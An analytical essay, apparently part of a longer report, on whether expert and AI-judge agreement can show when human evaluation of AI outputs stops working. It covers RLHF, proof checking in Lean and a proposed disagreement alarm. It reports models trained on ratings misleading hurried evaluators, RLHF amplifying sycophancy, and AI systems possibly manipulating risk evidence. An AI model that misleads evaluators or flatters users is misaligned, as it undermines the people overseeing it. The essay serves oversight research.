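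A later reanalysis, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, ICLR Blogposts), undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF causes this. It found that the training code cut the reading passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that predicted human ratings never received the passage. Training therefore had little chance to reward correct answers and could easily reward persuasive ones.

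Chandna and colleagues repaired the setup for the reading task that used general chatbot ratings. They also switched to a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they put the shortened passages back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as it had in their replication of the original experiment. They didn't rerun the other two tests, but they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming prompts.

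Wen and colleagues told the researchers who did the reanalysis that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators often can't check everything either. That is true of many evaluators, but the original paper presented the training as standard practice and didn't mention that information had been cut. The reanalysis also didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would have judged the repaired model's answers more accurately.

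The original evaluators still approved more wrong answers, regardless of how the model came to write them. This shows that people can be misled in the same direction, at least when they have little time. The passages were about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) long, which would take most people much longer than three minutes to read. The result is much weaker evidence about specialists who can take a day and look up the sources.

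Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk and say it has already occurred in products, though through training on users' reactions rather than on hired annotators' ratings. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering to be reliable. The paper also cites earlier evidence that human evaluators tend to prefer responses that match a user's beliefs.

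*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies a mathematical model of this process, in which a number β sets how hard training pushes towards highly rated replies. In the standard solution to such a model, training multiplies the odds of one kind of reply over another by:

e^(β × Δ)

Here Δ is the difference between the two replies' predicted ratings. Suppose raters choose a reply that endorses a user's false belief over an honest one 62% of the time, which corresponds to a Δ of about 0.5. If the model endorsed the false belief 20% of the time before training, it will do so 65% of the time after training with β = 4. Two of these raters would choose the same reply only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, so a preference that barely shows in their agreement rate can become the chatbot's usual behaviour.

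### Several AI graders instead of people

A developer who distrusts human raters might ask several AI models to vote. This helps only if the models make different mistakes. Ten AI judges supplied only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones would, which suggests that models often make the same mistakes.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. If 15 judges made independent errors and were each right 75% of the time on yes/no questions, their majority would be right 98% of the time. The 15 models' majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%).

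The comparison with the best model is a little unfair to voting, because identifying the best model requires an answer key. The paper also reads too much into its finding that, for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. It takes this to mean that the group "knows" the answer, but if a question has four options, 15 models guessing at random will include at least one correct guess 98.7% of the time.

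Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they were more accurate, came from the same developer, or shared the same underlying design. This may be partly because accurate models fail mainly on the hardest questions, where one wrong answer is especially plausible. When a developer uses its own models to grade one another, the graders are particularly likely to share the mistakes they are meant to catch.

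When all the models give the same "wrong" answer, the answer key may be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models got wrong on a multiple-choice test of more than 12,000 questions. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same one of the nine wrong options. If the models had been guessing, only about 23% would be expected to choose the most popular answer. The paper traces some of this agreement to flaws in the test. The FrontierMath audit used the same kind of signal to find errors that mathematicians had missed.

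AI graders may be more useful alongside people than in place of them. In Liu and colleagues' study, models agreed with one another (0.37 to 0.68) more than they agreed with people. When all five models assigned a label, the human coders had left it out 37% of the time. Comparing the two groups reveals conflicts that a panel of only people or only models would miss, and shows an expert which labels to check. However, models trained on human writing and ratings probably share many human errors, which this comparison would not reveal.

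### Fifteen thousand pages that experts had accepted

Expert agreement can also hold up under a very demanding test. In mathematics, a group describes the symmetries of an object, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians contributed to a proof that the list of these building blocks is complete. The proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles, far more than most experts could check themselves.

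In October 2026, Axiom Math completed a computer check of the whole proof in Lean, which confirmed that the theorem is correct. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that most of the problems in the published arguments were minor, such as typing errors, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. Of the problems found, 34 were more noteworthy, or about one per 440 pages.

The most serious problem was in a 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a specific group is a counterexample to one of the proof's essential claims. Two of the field's leading experts, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, worked with Axiom on the repair, which builds on a theory Solomon developed in 1976. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe the result as an alternative route to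 the theorem. The experts had therefore been right about the conclusion for 40 years but had accepted a faulty argument for part of it.

The way mathematicians read proofs helps to explain this. In an article in Plus, a mathematics magazine, Kevin Buzzard says they try to convince themselves that the methods are strong enough to prove the main result, rather than checking every line. A reader who does this can easily miss a false step, but if the methods are strong enough, someone can usually repair the proof.

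Mathematicians had also kept looking for mistakes. In *Errata for The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues (2022) list corrections to a later version of the proof and thank 18 mathematicians by name for finding errors. Fermat's Last Theorem has also held up under checking. DAPLab (2026) reports that AI agents produced a complete computer-checked proof of it in 11 days, using 29,500 intermediate theorems.

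These are among the most closely studied proofs in mathematics, so we can't infer from them how often experts are right about ordinary proofs. FrontierMath's problems had also passed expert review, yet many contained errors. The difference is probably due to how much checking each received, since the people in both cases were highly skilled.

Expert agreement is even weaker evidence when nobody has proved the claim. Computer scientists had long assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which limits how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. Their main evidence was that nobody had found a faster algorithm. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI announced a disproof in October 2026.

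The same article gives a reason to keep people involved even when a computer does the checking. OpenAI had released a solution to another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations, with a written proof and a version in Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two did not match. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably contains a solution, but a reader who took it as a check of the written proof would have been mistaken.

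Most panels that rate AI outputs have much less protection against shared errors than the classification of finite simple groups had. Several people read a chatbot's reply once, often in a few minutes, and nobody later builds on their verdict in a way that would expose a mistake. If they all approve the reply, their agreement is more like that of FrontierMath's early reviewers than that of specialists who have spent decades trying to correct a proof.

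## Using disagreement to mark the limit of human evaluation

Low agreement among experts might show when human evaluation has stopped working, although high agreement can't prove that it still works, because experts can share a mistake. A developer could have experts judge the outputs of each new model and record how often they agree. Before starting, the developer would set a minimum level of agreement. If agreement fell below that level, the experts' verdicts would no longer count as evidence that the model's outputs are correct, good or safe, and the developer would have to find other evidence or hold the model back.

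### The case for a marker

Measuring disagreement is fairly cheap, because developers already pay experts to rate outputs and would only need a second expert to rate some of the same ones. It also requires no answer key, which helps most when the work is so advanced that nobody could write one. If the questions have correct answers, low agreement also proves that some ratings are wrong, since two experts who agree on fewer than 80% of the outputs must average below 90% accuracy.

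Disagreement can also give an early warning. A bad treatment plan may take years to do visible harm, but two doctors can disagree about it on the day they read it. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* compares its alarm for AI judges to a smoke alarm, which can't identify the cause of a fire or put it out.

Naming the level in advance matters because a developer with a launch date can easily find reasons why this month's figure is good enough.

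### Whether anyone uses one

No one seems to have tried using expert disagreement to mark the limit of human evaluation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety framework of the company that makes Claude, sets its thresholds by capability, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The company acknowledges that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Outside reviewers of the company's risk reports must state whether they disagree with any key claims, and why. But the policy requires only one reviewer, and only in some circumstances, so it wouldn't necessarily produce a rate of agreement among reviewers.

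One passage in the policy addresses a worry similar to the one behind the proposal. Once AI can automate research, AI systems may do much of the analysis on which risk assessments depend. Under the policy, developers should then consider that those systems may have manipulated the evidence. Here too, the trigger for extra caution is a capability rather than a fall in agreement.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI was rewriting that framework in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews at each stage of development and tests of "monitorability", meaning how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. These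 tests also check whether oversight still works, but they measure whether monitors catch problems, not whether the monitors agree with each other.

The nearest thing to a floor in research is the minimum acceptable Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67 in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026). It checks whether experts can apply a set of editorial standards consistently, so a failure would have counted against the standards and not against human evaluation. The alarm in *Logical Consistency* does use disagreement to show that judges have fallen below a chosen standard, but that standard is a level of accuracy, and the paper doesn't follow a series of improving models. A similar rule may exist in the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, or in government guidance on testing AI.

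### What a usable rule has to fix

The simplest rule would be to set a minimum level of agreement among experts, and an alpha of 0.67 is an obvious candidate because social scientists already use it. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* reports that the highest alpha among three psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies on eight factors was 0.209, so they would have fallen below the minimum on every factor. They rated no replies from human therapists, so we can't tell whether such low agreement is specific to AI outputs or common in psychiatry. The 0.67 threshold also has no particular connection to the accuracy that a safety decision needs.

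A usable rule therefore needs a baseline for how much experts disagree about comparable work by people. The same experts should rate both kinds of work, mixed together and unlabelled, and the trigger should depend on how much more they disagree about the AI outputs. NeurIPS committees split over human-written papers before modern chatbots existed, so a similar split over AI-written papers would not show that those papers are harder to judge. Existing institutions sometimes provide a baseline. Epoch AI points out that at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones.

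*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a study in which 45 scientists judged points from human and AI reviews, also has a baseline. The study's results show why the developer must choose the agreement measure in advance.

| Question and source of the review | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough evidence? Human reviews | 83.9% | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| Enough evidence? AI reviews | 94.3% | 0.29 | 0.94 |
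| How significant? Human reviews | 60.2% | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| How significant? AI reviews | 59.3% | 0.22 | 0.45 |

On evidence, the scientists agreed more about AI reviews by every measure. On significance, kappa makes the AI reviews look harder to judge, while AC1 and raw agreement show almost no difference. A developer who could choose the measure after seeing the results could therefore report that the AI reviews were harder to judge on significance or that there was almost no difference.

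The experts also have to be comparable from one round to the next. Agreement on some psychiatric diagnoses varied widely between medical centres, so a new panel could change the level of agreement even if the AI stayed the same. Keeping the same people doesn't fully solve this, because they may come to think alike. Mixing some old outputs into every round would help. If agreement falls on the old outputs as well, the panel or the rubric has probably changed, but if it falls only on the new ones, the outputs are the more likely cause. Each expert should rate alone, without knowing which model produced an output. Experts also shouldn't see an AI system's suggested verdict, because that can raise agreement without making anyone more accurate.

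A larger sample lets the developer detect a smaller decline in agreement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in raw agreement from 85% to 80%, at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 900 outputs in each round, each rated by two experts. For a fall to 70%, about 120 outputs would be enough. If each rating took an hour, as comparisons on the GDPval benchmark did, 900 outputs would take 1,800 hours of expert time, so the method takes little time only when the outputs are short or the decline is large. At least part of the sample also needs more than two raters per output, because two are too few to show whether one unusually strict rater is causing the disagreement.

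The rule must specify whether the estimate alone or its whole confidence interval has to reach the minimum. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* had two experts label whether news sources were state-controlled, and alpha on the final test set was 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.83. The estimate is just above the 0.67 minimum but the lower end of the interval is below it, so the result passes only if the rule applies to the estimate alone. On an earlier set of sources, the same standard had produced an alpha of 0.93.

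It also has to specify what happens when agreement is too low. If a developer may call in a senior expert to settle disputes whenever this happens, as *NewsBench* did to complete its answer key, low agreement can never show that human evaluation has failed.

A company that must keep expert agreement above a minimum has a reason to raise it by any means available. It could narrow the rubric until only trivial questions remained, or stop inviting the expert who keeps dissenting. An outside body could run the panel instead, though it would need access to unreleased models.

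### False alarms

Agreement can fall because the developer has changed the tasks. Suppose experts agree on 95% of simple factual checks and 70% of judgements about quality. If 80% of the tasks are factual checks and the rest are judgements about quality, they agree on 90% of the outputs overall. The next model may be good enough that the developer tests it mainly on open-ended work, and factual checks might shrink to 40% of the tasks. Overall agreement would then drop to 80%, although the experts agree on each kind of task as often as before.

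A change in the mix of tasks can also hide a real decline in agreement. If agreement then fell to 90% on factual checks and 60% on quality, but factual checks returned to 80% of the tasks, overall agreement would rise from 80% to 84%.

Differences this large occur within real benchmarks. *ProactBench* (2026) tests whether a chatbot anticipates needs that the user hasn't mentioned. Agreement between an AI judge and the human consensus ranged from a kappa of 0.79 for one type of situation to 0.40 for another, and agreement among the human raters followed the same pattern. These figures are rough because they come from only 45 items. Reporting each type of task separately would prevent this kind of false alarm, but each type would then need a large enough sample.

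Changing the rubric can affect agreement even more. The 45 scientists agreed more often on whether a point in a review was correct than on how significant it was. A developer who replaced the first question with the second would see agreement fall by 26 percentage points, even with the same experts and reviews.

Keeping the tasks and rubric fixed creates a different problem. A better model will produce fewer bad outputs, and chance-corrected measures of agreement fall when one label becomes rare. The table shows this effect for two experts who make independent errors and remain 95% accurate.

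| Outputs that are acceptable | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.905 | 0.81 |
| 80% | 0.905 | 0.73 |
| 95% | 0.905 | 0.45 |
| 99% | 0.905 | 0.14 |

With a minimum agreement score of 0.67, the warning that experts can no longer judge outputs reliably would come before 90% of the outputs were acceptable. It would come because the model had improved, even though the experts were judging as well as ever.

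In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts rated analyses of lung cancer data by AI agents, some of which had extra task instructions. The intraclass correlation for overall quality was −0.15. The paper explains that negative values can occur in small samples when scores vary little between outputs compared with between raters. The two experts' scores differed by 0.67 points on average, while the extra instructions improved the average score by only 0.39 points. This is a good reason not to trust the panel's verdict on the instructions, but it doesn't show that the experts couldn't recognise a bad analysis.

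One remedy is to keep the share of flawed outputs in the sample constant. To do this, the developer needs to know which outputs are flawed, so the method loses part of its main advantage, which was that it didn't require known correct answers.

### Agreement that recovers while accuracy falls

A missed alarm is more dangerous than a false one. An illustration is two equally accurate experts answering yes/no questions about a model's outputs. At first the outputs are easy to judge. Then they become harder to judge, and the experts make more mistakes, independently of each other. Finally, the model's outputs mislead both experts in the same way on half of the items, and the experts judge the rest as well as before.

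| Stage | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both experts are 95% accurate | 0.905 | 0.95 |
| Both are 70% accurate | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Both are also misled on half of the items | 0.79 | 0.35 |

With a trigger at 0.70, the alarm goes off in the second stage but stops in the third, when the experts are wrong about most of the outputs. A developer who measured only in the first and third stages would see a modest decline and no alarm.

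The dip in agreement may never appear if both changes happen together. Suppose the experts' accuracy on the items that don't mislead them falls from 95% to 90%, 80% and then 70%, while the share of misleading items rises from zero to 20%, 40% and then 50%. Agreement falls only from 0.905 to 0.86, 0.81 and 0.79, while overall accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.72, 0.48 and 0.35.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how often an advanced model would mislead specialists who had enough time. But experiments have shown that people in a hurry can approve more wrong answers after a model has been trained for approval. At the very least, a developer whose alarm has gone off shouldn't treat a later rise in agreement as a sign that the problem is over without evidence that the experts have become more accurate.

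### Planted errors and later answers

The most direct way to get such evidence is to give the experts some outputs with known faults. The developer might change a dose in a treatment plan or insert a false step into an argument, mix the altered outputs with ordinary ones, and count how many the experts catch. This can reveal an error that every expert makes, because the developer knows the faults without relying on the experts' judgment. The developer must also include outputs known to be sound, since an expert who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

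A small test can't rule out occasional failures. If the experts catch all 50 errors planted in a test, they might still miss up to about 6% of similar errors (at 95% confidence).

A bigger difficulty is making the planted errors as hard to notice as the real ones. In the third stage of the illustration, the experts would judge only 35% of the test items correctly if those items misled them as often as the model's own outputs do. If the planted errors were clumsy and misled nobody, the experts would score 70%, and the developer would badly overestimate their accuracy on the model's outputs. The developer could take realistic test items from past outputs that experts approved but that later proved wrong. Another AI system could also write persuasive errors, though they may differ from the ones the model makes.

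A developer can also use questions whose answers are not yet known, for example by having experts judge an AI system's predictions about an experiment before anyone runs it. Neither the experts nor the model can have seen the answer, and nobody has to make up an error for the experts to find. However, the results describe the model and the experts as they were when the experiment began, and may come too late to inform a decision about release.

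Later events don't always provide a clear answer either. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, checked research questions against later outcomes. A non-expert and a professional annotation team judged, among other things, whether a question had been resolved, and their agreement was low (kappa 0.17). The study attributes some of this disagreement to its instructions, which didn't precisely define "substantially resolved." Two leading AI models gave the same label for 67 of 90 items (kappa 0.60), but their agreement doesn't show that the labels were correct. A developer who wants to use later outcomes should specify from the start what result would count as a yes.

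### What a machine-checked proof settles

In mathematics, a computer can check work that no panel could read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The proof, which Alpöge found with Claude, was about 17 million lines of Lean code. The organisation that develops Lean ran it through its checker and confirmed that it was correct.

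The checking depends on a small program called a kernel. Programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Agreement between these versions is much better evidence than agreement between experts who all learned from the same textbooks.

But Lean checks only that a proof establishes a formal statement, and the statement may not mean what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a two-line example. The code appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean will accept the statement as well-formed but will never accept a proof of it. A statement that is true but too weak is harder to notice, because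 it can have a valid proof.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Lean code accompanied about 290 of the theorems. In around 38 of these cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw Lean code next to the paper could easily have assumed that it covered the main result.

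Checking the statement can also be hard. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the relevant ones carefully. According to the post, the best evidence that the statement is right is that a proof exists. That is plausible, since a mistake in a definition would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove. Still, 5,600 lines are far easier to check than the 15,000 pages of the original proof.

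### The Yang–Mills committee

Yang–Mills theory is the clearest example of the division of labour between people and machines. Physicists use its equations to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and the predictions match experiments extremely well, but mathematicians wanted proof that the theory was logically sound. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that pure Yang–Mills theory exists in this sense. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the proof is about a million lines of Lean, and a version in ordinary mathematical language is 1,147 pages long.

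OpenAI convened a committee of five physicists to assess the result. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statement in the code matched the standard ones, and whether the formal and informal versions agreed. A week later they said they were satisfied, although "we do not claim to fully understand" the long written proof.

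Douglas and colleagues explained in their statement of 25 November why the committee was still necessary. A computer can check whether the formal proof is valid, but they found it harder to establish "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The theorem that OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

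The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relies on. Mint traces the techniques to Tadeusz Balaban, who developed them in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. No proof checker can judge such a claim, because judging it requires knowing how far the earlier work had got.

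Experts still disagree about what the theorem achieves. The existence of Yang–Mills theory is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems. In a blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University argues that OpenAI's result doesn't count as that half. He quotes the official problem statement, which excludes a weak form of existence unless other techniques also establish properties of the resulting theory, and says OpenAI proved only the weak form. Arthur Jaffe, who wrote the problem statement with Witten, is on the committee, so its members were well placed to judge what the problem requires. However, the committee didn't directly address Woit's objection in its statement of 25 November.

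The proof's validity was settled, and the committee had just noticed a weakness in the formal theorem that the computer could not detect. But if a developer asked a panel of experts whether the AI system had solved half of the Millennium problem, they might split evenly, and a marker based on that question would wrongly suggest that people could no longer evaluate the work.

### Different limits in different fields

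The Yang–Mills case also suggests a broader objection to the proposal, that there may be no single level of AI capability at which human evaluation stops working. Psychiatrists disagreed about chatbot replies they could read in a minute, while mathematicians can rely on a 17-million-line proof that none of them will ever read, provided they understand the statement it proves. In both cases, the difficulty of evaluation depends at least as much on the question and the available tools as on the model's capability.

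Some tasks remain easy to score even when AI systems do better than any person. Epoch AI gives the example of AlgoTune, which measures how much an AI system can speed up numerical programs. Human experts provide a baseline, but a computer can still measure improvement after a system passes it. Epoch AI has also collected mathematical problems that people have failed to solve but whose proposed solutions a program can check.

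A developer could set a separate marker for each kind of judgement. This seems better than a single marker, but it produces more false alarms. If 20 independent markers each have a 5% chance of a false alarm per round, the chance that at least one goes off in a given round is 64%. Counting an alarm only when it recurs in a fresh sample lowers that chance to about 5%, but it takes more expert time and slows the response.

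With separate markers for each field, the developer would also have to decide what a failure in one field means. Averaging across fields would be misleading, because a decision to release a model may depend on one particular judgement. If the case for releasing a chatbot depends on psychiatrists' judgements of its replies to people in crisis, strong agreement among mathematicians would not make up for disagreement among the psychiatrists.
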